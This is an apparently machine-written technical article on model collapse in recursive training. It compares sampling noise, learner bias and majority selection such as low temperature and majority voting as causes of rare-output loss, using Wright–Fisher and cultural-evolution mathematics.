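# Loss of rare outputs in recursive training: majority selection compared with sampling noise and learner error

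## Three ways a rare output can disappear

Recursive training means training a generative model, such as a chatbot's language model, wholly or partly on material that an earlier model produced. Developers often do this on purpose by having one model write examples to train the next. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data for alignment, the stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, was synthetic. Recursive training also happens unintentionally, because developers collect training text from the public web, much of which is already machine-translated.

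When such a chain runs for several rounds, rare answers, phrasings and facts tend to disappear from the models' output. Chance can remove them, since each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. The learner can also make errors when it fits that sample. Finally, a step in the loop may favour outputs because they are already common, which increases their share further. Researchers who study human culture call this conformist copying. The causes need different remedies, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a preference for common outputs.

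### One turn of the loop

Recursive training fits a model to data, generates new data from that model, and fits a second model to the generated data. Suppose a model fitted to human text answers the request "name a musical instrument" with "piano" 60% of the time, "guitar" 35% and "oboe" 5%. Its developers make this request 100 times and train a second model on the answers. In the simplest case, the second model's probabilities equal the frequencies in that sample. If two of the 100 answers were "oboe", the second model answers "oboe" 2% of the time. Each such round is a generation, and the second model's output becomes the training data for a third model.

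When 5% of a model's answers are oboes, a sample of 100 contains five on average, but about 12% of samples contain two or fewer. The chance that the next 100 answers include no oboe is 0.6% if the rate is still 5%, and 13% if it has fallen to 2%. Once a sample contains no oboe, a model that only reproduces its training frequencies cannot produce one again unless someone adds data from outside the chain.

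In Gilestro's version of the same loop, the child model is fitted to *n* samples drawn from the parent model and, optionally, *m* samples of verified real data. The resampling step is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of chance inheritance in population genetics. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already made that comparison for language models.

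Developers also have to decide whether to replace all earlier data with new output at each generation or accumulate data by adding the new output to what they already have. Much of the theory assumes replacement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that replacement is an unrealistic picture of how leading laboratories train their models.

### The tail, and what it means for a model to collapse

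The tail of a distribution is its low-frequency outcomes, such as rare words, unusual answers and minority styles. In the example the tail is only the oboe, but real text has a long tail of many items, each with close to negligible frequency. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the tail matters because low-probability events are often important to marginalised groups and because people need them to understand complex systems.

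Their paper made "model collapse" the usual name for degradation under recursive training, and it distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail. For example, a chain of models may no longer produce "oboe" but still divide its answers between piano and guitar. In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety, as when the chain answers "piano" every time.

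Other researchers use the term differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 publications on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Several concern average performance on real data, which can worsen for reasons unrelated to rare items. In one proof by Shumailov and colleagues, for instance, the distance between the fitted bell curve and the true one grows without limit because the fitted curve's centre drifts away, while its width shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic scenarios are mostly avoidable, but they take the threat to the tail seriously. The discussion below covers only the tail.

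### Three errors, and a gap in the list

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three sources of error that compound over the generations.

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from the finite number of samples. It vanishes as the number of samples goes to infinity. An item with a probability below 1 in *M* will appear, on average, less than once in a sample of *M*, and the chance that the next model never sees it is about 37% or higher.
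- **Functional expressivity error** comes from a model too limited to represent the data. Their example is fitting one bell curve to data that really come from two: even unlimited data would not make the fit right. A limited network can give zero probability to things that do occur, or some probability to things that never do.
- **Functional approximation error** comes from the learning procedure, such as a structural bias in the optimisation method or the choice of what to optimise. It would remain with infinite data and a perfectly expressive model.

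They rank the statistical error as primary and the two functional errors as secondary. The statistical error is the sampling noise shown in the example. The two functional errors, grouped here as learner bias, both make a trained model depart systematically from its training data.

Majority selection is any step that favours common outputs by design, and none of the three types of error covers it. Such steps are ordinary in practice. Developers lower a model's temperature setting, which concentrates its choices on the most likely words, or they collect several answers to a question and keep the most frequent one. The language-model experiment in the same paper generated its training text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of drawing at random. Shumailov and colleagues note that other types of error exist, but the example they give is the limited numerical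 precision of computers.

The omission matters because majority selection would also produce the pattern shown in the paper's diagram, where probable events are overestimated and improbable ones underestimated. The diagram lists finite sampling and approximate fitting as the sources of this pattern.

### Conformist transmission

Conformist transmission, the idea that fills the gap, comes from the study of cultural evolution, which treats habits, words and beliefs as things people inherit by copying one another. Boyd and Richerson (1985) analysed it in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* as a form of frequency-dependent bias, meaning that how common a thing is affects how likely people are to copy it.

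The baseline for comparison is unbiased copying, in which each person copies a randomly chosen member of the population. If 60% of a population behaves in a certain way, 60% of the next generation will too, other forces aside. Conformist transmission raises that share, to 65% in an illustration from Henrich and Boyd (1998), *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*.

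So the test of conformity is whether people adopt the common variant *disproportionately*. Copying a 60% variant 60% of the time is not conformity, although the majority variant still collects the most copies. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, point out that social psychologists would probably call it conformity all the same, because their classic sense of the word does not require disproportion. They express the stricter sense in a formula. If a fraction *x* of the population has variant A and the rest has variant B, the probability of adopting A is

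*x*^θ / (*x*^θ + (1 − *x*)^θ).

The exponent θ (*f* in the paper) measures the strength of conformity. At θ = 1 the formula returns *x*, so copying is unbiased. At θ = 2 a variant at 60% frequency has a 69% chance of adoption.

The formula has no term for a wish to fit in, so it also applies to machines. A model that reproduces its training frequencies and generates by sampling from its own probabilities is an unbiased copier. The piano's proportionate share is 60 answers in 100, and the loop becomes conformist only if some step gives it more than that.

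In *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths (2024) proposed using ideas from cultural evolution to understand collapse. *Nature* published the letter on 19 September 2024, eight weeks after the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Some catalogues list the letter by Smith and colleagues as *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*.

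A cultural explanation need not be conformist, however. Kirby and Griffiths are known for work on iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges on the learners' prior, the expectations they held before seeing any data. Because of this learner bias, whatever the prior favours will spread, even if it started out rare.

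Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, have since tested the iterated-learning account on two language models of about seven billion parameters. They ran ten generations, starting each from the same base model so that only the data passed from one generation to the next. Without filtering, a measure of how systematically sentence form follows meaning rose to 0.47 within three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They consider this rise and fall the prediction unique to their theory. They concede that any sampling process would lose rare items, so tail loss alone does not support the theory. Their default settings also lowered the temperature to 0.8 and cut off the least likely words before each draw, so the main runs combined sampling noise, learner bias and majority selection.

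### Telling the mechanisms apart

The three ways can largely be told apart by the expected change in a variant's frequency over one generation. If the same round were run thousands of times from the same starting model, the expected change would be the average new frequency minus the old one.

With sampling noise alone, the expected change in an answer's frequency is zero. In the notation of UBC's *Genetic Drift* lecture slides, E[*p*′] = *p*, where *p* is the frequency now and *p*′ is the frequency in the next generation. Samples with two oboes balance samples with eight. The oboe can still disappear. If the chain runs long enough without outside data, every answer but one will vanish, and the oboe has a 5% chance of being the one that remains. Out of 100 such chains, about 95 lose the oboe and about five end up producing only oboes, so the average stays at 5%.

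Under majority selection the expected change is negative for minority variants. With two variants the minority is whichever has less than half, but with more than two the answer depends on the whole distribution. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, work out a case in which each learner observes three randomly chosen members of the previous generation and leans towards a variant that two of them share. The frequency *p*ᵢ of variant *i* then becomes

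*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ + *D* *p*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ − Σ*p*ⱼ²),

where *D* is the strength of conformity and Σ*p*ⱼ² is the sum of all the squared frequencies, which equals the chance that two randomly drawn answers match. A variant gains if its frequency exceeds that sum and loses if it falls short. For the three instruments the sum is 0.485, so the guitar loses ground at 35% just as the oboe does at 5%. But if the oboe's 5% faced 95 rival instruments at 1% each, the sum would be only 0.012 and the oboe would be the favoured variant. At *D* = 0 the expected change is zero again.

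Learner bias can slow collapse or speed it up. Gilestro tested trained networks in the recursive loop, comparing their outputs with a known true distribution. Two sequence-generating networks smoothed the distribution by giving probability to items they had never seen, and they collapsed more slowly than sampling noise alone predicts. An image-generating network concentrated probability on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than sampling noise alone predicts.

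The table shows one generation of the example. The conformist column uses θ = 2, with the formula extended to three answers. The smoothing learner spreads a tenth of its probability evenly across ten instruments, seven of which do not appear in the data. These two columns assume an unlimited sample, so chance does not affect their values.

| Answer | First model | Unbiased copying, average of many runs | Conformist copying | Smoothing learner |
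|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 60% | 60% | 74.2% | 55% |
| Guitar | 35% | 35% | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Oboe | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Seven other instruments | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

A second conformist generation would take the oboe to about 1 in 23,000, still with no sampling noise at all.

A single chain is not enough to distinguish the mechanisms by their expected change, because it gives only one draw. A fall from 5% to 2% in one run is compatible with every mechanism. An experimenter needs many runs, or samples so large that chance hardly matters.

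Even then, a negative average for the oboe does not identify its cause, because the learner might be biased against oboes. An experimenter could test for this by exchanging the starting frequencies. A conformist rule responds only to frequency, so it would now favour the oboe, whereas a biased learner would go on reducing oboes. Sharpening by the learner is harder to distinguish from majority selection. Gilestro reproduces sharpening by adding a temperature to the copying step, and with a suitable temperature the result would match the conformist column exactly. However, sharpening happens when the model fits its data, and majority selection happens when someone generates or chooses the data, so an experimenter can separate them by changing the generation method while keeping the learner the same.

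### Two meanings of "drift"

Much of the literature uses the word "drift" to discuss these mechanisms, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings. In genetics, it means random change in frequencies, with no expected direction. In physics and stochastic calculus (the mathematics of random processes), it means the directed change that remains after the randomness is averaged out. *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model* avoids the word because of this conflict. Biologists do not fully agree on what drift is either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*.

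The phrase "conformist drift" uses "drift" in the directed sense, for a population that moves towards its majority. A geneticist would find the phrase close to a contradiction, because genetic drift is undirected, and Henrich and Boyd describe conformist transmission as a directional force. Gilestro uses both senses in one paper, identifying model collapse with genetic drift but also writing that a lineage "drifts toward its own most common behaviour", which undirected change does not do on average. "Neutral drift" avoids the confusion if it refers only to random change from finite sampling, with an expected change of zero.

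## The mathematics of sampling with no preference

Neutral drift is the easiest mechanism to study alone, because only chance can change the output of an unbiased copier. The population geneticists Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright modeled this case in the 1920s and early 1930s to describe how gene variants spread or vanish in a finite population.

### Why refitting frequencies is the Wright–Fisher process

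In the Wright–Fisher model, a population contains *n* gene copies. Each copy in the next generation takes its type from an old copy picked at random, and the same old copy can be picked many times. Recursive training repeats this procedure with answers. If a model answers "oboe" with probability *p* and its developers draw *n* answers, the number of oboes *K* follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

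where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. The next model then answers "oboe" with probability *p*′ = *K*/*n*. This is the Wright–Fisher rule, symbol for symbol. The "population" is the training sample, so its size is the number of examples and has nothing to do with how many models exist.

A language model generates each word according to the words before it. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed a simple version of such a model, a classifier with a separate score for every pair of context and next word. When they minimised the standard training loss, the fitted probability of each word equalled its observed frequency after that context. Each context therefore follows its own Wright–Fisher process, in which *n* is the number of training examples for that context alone. Even in a corpus of a billion words,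 *n* is only 20 for a phrase that occurs 20 times.

### What one generation does

The binomial distribution gives three results directly.

- **The expected change is zero.** The expected number of oboes is *np*, so E[*p*′] = *np*/*n* = *p*.
- **The variance of the new frequency is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.** Each draw contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the count. The *n* independent draws add up to *np*(1 − *p*), and dividing the count by *n* divides its variance by *n*².
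- **The chance of dropping out in one generation is (1 − *p*)^*n*.** Every one of the *n* draws has to be something else.

In the instrument example, with 100 answers per generation, the typical fluctuation (the square root of the variance) is 4.9 percentage points for the piano at 60% and 2.2 points for the oboe at 5%. That is 8% of the piano's share but 44% of the oboe's. Chance moves the shares of rare answers further relative to their size, and those shares start close to zero, though chance does not lower them on average.

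The dropout probability of a rare item is close to *e*^(−*np*), so it depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of copies. An item with ten expected copies drops out in about one generation in 22,000, and an item with three drops out in about one in 20.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves these formulas for a model of single-word frequencies. It also shows that when new text replaces only a fraction α of the corpus, the expected change is still zero and the variance is multiplied by α².

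### Variety falls although no frequency is expected to fall

Heterozygosity, *H*, is the probability that two items drawn at random from a distribution differ. To find its expected value one generation later, draw two items from the new model. This amounts to picking two entries, with replacement, from the sample of *n* on which that model trained. With probability 1/*n* both picks land on the same entry, and the items match. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability *H*. The expected new value is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)*H*, and after *t* generations

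E[*H*ₜ] = *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*.

Seddik and colleagues prove the same result in terms of the chance of a match, 1 − *H*. Gilestro checked the formula against a simulation, which agreed to within 0.5%. For the three instruments, *H*₀ is 0.515, and with 100 answers per generation the expected value of *H* halves in 69 generations.

Average variety (*H*) falls in every generation under neutral drift, so a falling average is not evidence of majority selection. To tell the two mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to track the frequencies of particular items.

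### Why a 1% item is lost 99% of the time

Without outside data, every chain ends with a single answer, because in every generation there is some chance that all *n* draws will be the same.

Because the expected change is zero, we can then work out the odds as we did for the oboe. An item that starts at 1% must take over in 1% of chains and vanish from the other 99%, or its average frequency would not stay at 1%. An item's chance of fixation (becoming the only one left) therefore equals its starting share.

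Every answer in a training sample is a copy of some answer in the sample before it. After enough rounds of training, all *n* answers descend from a single entry in the first sample. No entry has an advantage, so each has a 1/*n* chance of being that ancestor, and an item with 1% of the entries has a 1% chance of supplying that ancestor.

Shumailov and colleagues state this result for any discrete distribution that the learner fits perfectly. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, extends the collapse to a single point to much more general sample spaces, which can include continuous curves. His proof also uses averages that stay constant from one generation to the next. A steady supply of fresh outside data, however small, changes this outcome.

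Under neutral drift, an item's chance of being the only survivor equals its initial share. The most common item is therefore the most likely survivor, which can make the result look like conformity. Suppose one answer starts with 60% of the outputs and a thousand rare answers start with 0.04% each. One of the rare answers would be the only one left in 40% of chains under neutral drift, but in none under majority selection with an unlimited sample.

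The time a chain takes to finish is harder to calculate exactly. Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected time has a lower bound of order *n* and an upper bound of order *n*². For the three instruments, with *n* = 100 answers per generation, the bounds are about 78 and 5,100 generations. Their simulations suggest that the true time grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

### When a rare item disappears

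Most of the tail vanishes long before a chain reaches fixation. Benati, Londei and colleagues derived a formula for the timing in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025). Their argument follows, with the last part shortened.

1. One generation changes *p* by a random amount with mean zero and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a rare item 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the variance is about *p*/*n*.
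2. When *n* is large, each change is small, and a continuous random motion approximates the sequence: d*p* = √(*p*/*n*) d*W*. Here d*W* is a random step with mean zero and variance equal to the time elapsed. The motion stops for good if *p* reaches zero.
3. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951. A quick route to the part needed here is to take the average of *e*^(−λ*p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the frequency at generation *t* and λ is any positive number. This average equals *e*^(−*pv*), where *v* starts at λ and changes at the rate −*v*²/(2*n*). Solving for *v* gives 1/(1/λ + *t*/(2*n*)).
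4. Let λ grow without limit. The quantity *e*^(−λ*p*ₜ) stays at 1 in chains that have lost the item and shrinks to 0 in all the others, so its average becomes the probability of loss. At the same time *v* becomes 2*n*/*t*.

The probability that an item of starting frequency *p* has gone by generation *t* is therefore

*e*^(−2*np*/*t*).

With 10,000 samples per generation, an item with an initial frequency of 0.001 has ten copies on average, so 2*np* is 20. The probability that the item has disappeared is *e*^(−2), about 14%, by generation 10 and *e*^(−0.2), about 82%, by generation 100.

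The continuous approximation is poor for the first few generations because real generations are discrete steps. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a bound for discrete generations. Each copy of a rare item leaves a random number of copies in the next sample, one on average, and the item disappears when every line of copies has died out. The probability of loss by generation *t* is at most *e*^(−*npg*ₜ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₜ₊₁ = 1 − *e*^(−*g*ₜ). The bound is almost exact for rare items. As *t* grows, *g*ₜ approaches 2/*t*, and the bound agrees with the continuous approximation.

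For the item with ten expected copies, the figures are:

| Generation | Chance of loss, continuous formula | Chance of loss, step by step | Expected *H*, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.0001% | 0.005% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 14% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 37% | 40% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 67% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 82% | 82% | 99.0% |

By generation 100, about four in five such items have disappeared, but expected heterozygosity (*H*) has fallen by only 1%. Common items dominate *H*, so a developer who monitored only *H* would miss the loss of rare items.

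The formula also implies that an item's chance of being lost reaches one half after about 2.9 generations for each expected copy. That is 29 generations for an item with ten copies and 2,900 for one with a thousand. This rule of thumb underestimates the risk for an item with a single expected copy, which has a 53% chance of being lost by the second generation.

Suresh and colleagues call collapse slow, because relatively frequent words would survive a very large number of generations, while Seddik and colleagues expect a model to collapse fairly quickly within any given context. These descriptions are compatible because they refer to different sample sizes. A word that occurs a thousand times in a corpus may follow a particular phrase only once. The word is then safe for many generations, but its use after that phrase could be lost much sooner.

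Suresh and colleagues also tested their bounds on text. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every generation produced a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The proof covers only single-word frequencies, but the bounds closely matched the share of distinct tokens that survived in models with longer contexts.

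For small samples, a computer can calculate the exact probability of every possible count. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses this method to forecast six generations of training on a pool of 128 examples. The pool includes fresh real examples, and a rare type starts at 5% of it. Without the fresh examples, the chance of losing the rare type within six generations is at most 18%, according to the step-by-step bound.

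### The first loss among many items

With many items at risk, the first loss comes much earlier than the typical one. Benati and colleagues treat the items as independent and multiply their survival probabilities. The chance that all *M* items are still present at generation *t* is

(1 − *e*^(−2*np*₁/*t*)) × (1 − *e*^(−2*np*₂/*t*)) × … × (1 − *e*^(−2*np*_M/*t*)).

Adding up this probability over all times gives the average time of the first loss, which is proportional to *n*. The items are not really independent, because their frequencies must sum to 1, but the paper proves that this average equals an older exact result by Baxter and colleagues for the continuous version of Wright–Fisher. The older formula has a term for every subset of items, or about a billion terms for 30 items, while the new one has a single factor per item.

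With 10,000 samples per generation and three equally common items, the first item disappears after about 11,500 generations on average. With thirty equally common items, the average falls to about 364 generations, because each item is a tenth as common and ten times as many items could disappear first.

To test the formula, Benati and colleagues simulated 100 items of unequal frequency with a million samples per generation. Over 1,000 runs, the first item disappeared after 45.6 generations on average, compared with a predicted 46.4. The simulated and predicted distributions of times did not differ significantly. Benati and colleagues also report that the formula matched results from a small neural network retrained on its own predictions.

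The formula is less accurate for small problems. For five equally common items, the simulated times differed detectably from the prediction with fewer than 200 samples. For three or four items, the average times were off by about 9% in some tests. The paper attributes these discrepancies to the continuous approximation, which the table above also suggests.

### Bell curves that narrow while their average width stays the same

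Continuous data such as images have no fixed list of items that can disappear, so theorists often study a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) instead. Its tails thin as its variance shrinks. In each generation, the learner draws *n* numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses them to define the next curve.

The usual estimate of variance is the sum of the squared distances from the sample mean, divided by *n* − 1. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* makes the estimate unbiased, so the expected variance is the same in every generation. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that with this estimator the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

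Both statements are true because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. In a simplified case, the factor is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. After two generations, the four equally likely results are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.25 times the original variance. They average 1, but three of the four are below 1, since a 50% fall and a 50% rise, in either order, leave 75% of the original.

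Over many generations, the average *logarithm* of the factor determines how the typical chain changes, and it is negative whenever the factor varies. For the bell curve it is about −1/*n* per generation. With 100 samples, the median variance is about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500. The average variance stays at 100% because a shrinking minority of chains have enormous variances. Similarly, under fixation, a 1% item's average share stays at 1% because the item takes over a few chains.

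Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated a version in which the learner knows the mean and estimates only the variance. They ran 10,000 chains with 100 samples per generation and a starting variance of 1. The variance was at or below 0.05 in about 10% of chains after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500, when the largest variance in any chain exceeded 10,000. The expected squared error of the estimate grows without limit, even though the variance shrinks in almost every chain.

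For this reason Xu and colleagues argue for defining collapse by what probably happens in one chain rather than by an average over many. A laboratory trains one chain of models, and that chain will almost certainly narrow. Pooling the output of many chains would also hide the loss, because the centres of their curves drift apart. Shumailov and colleagues calculate that this drift increases the spread of the pooled output by a factor of about 1 + *t*/*n*.

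Maximum likelihood, the standard principle for fitting such models, shrinks the variance further because it divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by (*n* − 1)/*n*. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) call this downward bias familiar. With 100 samples per generation, expected variance falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations, and median variance falls to about 13%.

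The same factor, 1 − 1/*n*, governs heterozygosity, because in both cases a finite sample is on average slightly less varied than its source. A learner that copies the sample exactly also copies this deficit, even with no preference for the centre of the curve. The deficit approaches zero as *n* grows.

Suresh and colleagues prove that the probability that the curve's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) still exceeds a value ε after *t* generations is at most (σ₀/ε)*e*^(−*t*/(4*n* − 1)), where σ₀ is the starting value. The number of generations needed for near-certain collapse therefore grows at most in proportion to *n*. They prove a similar bound for an equal mixture of two bell curves fitted with an approximate method.

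### Growing samples and unlimited samples

Larger samples slow every process described so far, but no fixed sample size stops them. If *n*ₜ is the sample size at generation *t*, the expected share of heterozygosity that survives is the product of the factors 1 − 1/*n*ₜ over all generations. This product stays above zero only if the sum of the 1/*n*ₜ is finite. Increasing the sample size in proportion to *t* is not enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but increasing it in proportion to *t*^1.1 is.

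Xu and colleagues find the same threshold when the learner estimates the mean of a bell curve with known variance. If the sample doubles every generation, the expected squared error never exceeds twice the error from the original real data. The threshold is higher for a biased learner. In their example, every estimate is too high by 1/√*n*ₜ, so the errors accumulate instead of partly cancelling, and samples must grow faster than *t*² to prevent collapse.

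Riis's Theorem 1 assumes an unlimited sample and an n-gram learner that reproduces its training frequencies exactly and generates by sampling from them. Since *n* already denotes the sample size, let *m* be the length of the word sequences the learner counts, so that it predicts each word from the *m* − 1 before it, and let *s* be the number of words in the vocabulary. Riis finds every fixed point of the loop, meaning every distribution that the next generation reproduces unchanged.

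For single words (*m* = 1), every possible set of frequencies is a fixed point. For longer sequences, the frequencies need only fit together as running text, which means that the text must enter each sequence of *m* − 1 words as often as it leaves it. These distributions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube but possibly with many more dimensions. It has *s*^(*m* − 1)(*s* − 1) dimensions, and its corners correspond to texts that repeat one cycle forever.

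With a vocabulary of two words, A and B, and sequences of length two, AB must occur as often as BA, because a text that moves from A to B must move back before it can do so again. The polytope is then a triangle. Its corners are the texts AAAA…, BBBB… and ABAB…, and every point inside it is a mixture of the three. With ten words instead of two, the polytope has over a million corners.

None of these fixed points attracts the others. A distribution in which B is one word in a million is as stable as one in which A and B are equally common. Finite sampling moves the model at random from one fixed point to another, with no tendency to return. An unsmoothed model of this kind can lose a word only if a finite sample misses it. With unlimited samples, the word would keep its frequency indefinitely.

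## The mathematics of majority selection without noise

With an unlimited sample and a perfect learner, which reproduces its training frequencies exactly, only selection can change the frequencies. Each generation's frequencies then determine the next generation's, so a short calculation gives the frequencies in every generation of a chain.

Selection compounds in such a chain. Riis proves that standard next-token training recovers the distribution behind the training texts whenever the model can represent it. So if a selection step raises the piano's share of the text from 60% to 70%, the next model starts from 70%, and the next selection step acts on that share.

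### Temperature is a conformity exponent

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, use a version of the conformist rule that works for any number of variants. Without their extra term for new inventions, the rule is

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ^θ / Σ*p*ⱼ^θ,

where the sum runs over all the variants.

A language model's temperature setting does the same thing. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to exponentiate each one and divide by the total. Temperature *T* divides every score by *T* before this step. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. Dividing by *T* and exponentiating therefore gives *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) times a constant, and the constant cancels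 when the model divides by the total. The result is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ*p*ⱼ^(1/*T*),

which is the conformist rule with θ = 1/*T*. A temperature of 0.5 is a conformity exponent of 2, and a temperature of 0.9 is an exponent of about 1.11. At *T* = 1 the model is an unbiased copier. Above 1 it is anti-conformist, because rare tokens get more than their share.

### Log-odds grow by a factor of θ

To follow the rule over many generations, divide the formula for variant *i* by the formula for variant *j*. The sums cancel, leaving

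*p*ᵢ′/*p*ⱼ′ = (*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ)^θ.

Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

log(*p*ᵢ′/*p*ⱼ′) = θ log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ).

The logarithm of the ratio between two shares is their log-odds. Each generation multiplies it by θ, so *t* generations multiply it by θ^*t*.

Suppose two answers start at 60% and 40%, with θ = 2. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and each generation squares them, giving 2.25, then 5.06, then 25.6. The majority answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96%.

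A milder setting takes longer but has the same outcome. Suppose a 5% answer competes with a single 95% answer at a temperature of 0.9. The log-odds in favor of the common answer start at ln 19, or 2.94. The first generation lowers the rare answer's share only to 3.7%, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. Ten generations multiply the log-odds by (1/0.9)^10 = 2.87, which brings them to 8.44 and leaves the rare answer with about 0.02%, or one output in 4,650. The decline speeds up, with the rare answer's share shrinking by a factor of 1.4 in the first generation and 2.3 in the tenth.

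At the same temperature, the 5% answer would fall below 0.1% in nine generations. It would take 85 generations at a temperature of 0.99 and two at 0.5. Any exponent above 1 eventually drives the rarer answer toward zero. Kunst and Mesoudi make the same point about human groups, where even an exponent of 1.1 takes the initially more common trait to fixation. With that exponent, a 60% majority passes 99% in 26 generations.

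Without noise, the multiplication rule also makes the effect of temperature reversible. One generation at temperature 0.5 doubles the log-odds, and a second at temperature 2 halves them, which restores the original frequencies exactly. This works only because no answer's frequency reaches zero. In a real training set of 1,000 examples, an answer with a frequency of 0.02% would usually be missing, and no later change in temperature could restore it.

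### Tokens and whole answers

The match between temperature and conformity is exact for each choice of the next token, and therefore for one-token answers, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test. Most answers contain several tokens, and for those the match is only approximate.

Suppose a model gives three answers to the instrument question: "the piano" 40% of the time, "a guitar" 30% and "a violin" 30%. Its first word is therefore "the" 40% of the time and "a" 60%. Applying θ = 2 to the whole answers would raise "the piano" to 47%. But a temperature of 0.5 acts on the first word before the model has chosen an instrument, so it favours "a". This lowers "the piano" to 31%, although it was the most common answer. After three generations, "the piano" is down to 3.8%, while "a guitar" and "a violin" have 48% each.

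Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general. Raising whole sequences to a power favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, whereas low temperature favours tokens with many less likely ones. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Temperature rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every step, so it divides each answer's weight by the product of the totals at each step. The whole-answer rule divides every answer's weight by the same total, so the two rules agree only if that product is the same for every possible answer. In the example, the total at the second word is 1 after "the" and 0.5 after "a", and dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of the guitar and the violin. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), reproducing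 the whole-answer rule one token at a time requires information about everything that could follow each candidate token.

Low temperature always favors the most common next token, but it may make the most common complete answer less likely. An experimenter who counts only complete answers could therefore miss the selection or get its direction wrong.

### Majority of three

Voting acts directly on complete answers. Developers without an answer key can ask a model the same question several times and train the next model on the most frequent answer, which is called a majority-vote pseudo-label.

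Take two possible answers, A with frequency *p* and B with frequency 1 − *p*, and three samples per question. A wins if all three samples are A, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A's new frequency is the sum:

*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Boyd and Richerson's original model of conformist transmission also has three samples, because each learner observes three people. *Conformity in mate choice* states their formula as

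*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At *D* = 1 the added term multiplies out to 3*p*² − *p* − 2*p*³. Adding *p* leaves 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the same expression as before. Training on the majority of three samples is therefore the strongest form of conformity in the 1985 model. An intermediate *D* also has a practical meaning: it describes a training set in which a fraction *D* of the answers come from three-sample votes and the rest from single samples.

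An answer with a 5% probability falls to 0.7% after one generation of three-sample majority voting and to 0.016% after two. The decline is steeper with more votes, as the table shows for two competing answers.

| Samples per vote | New share of a 5% answer | New share of a 40% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 26.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% |

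With one sample there is no vote, so the loop copies the distribution of answers without bias. Two samples give the same result if a coin toss settles ties, because an answer with probability *p* wins with probability *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*. With unlimited samples the majority answer always wins, so every minority answer disappears in a single generation, even one at 49%.

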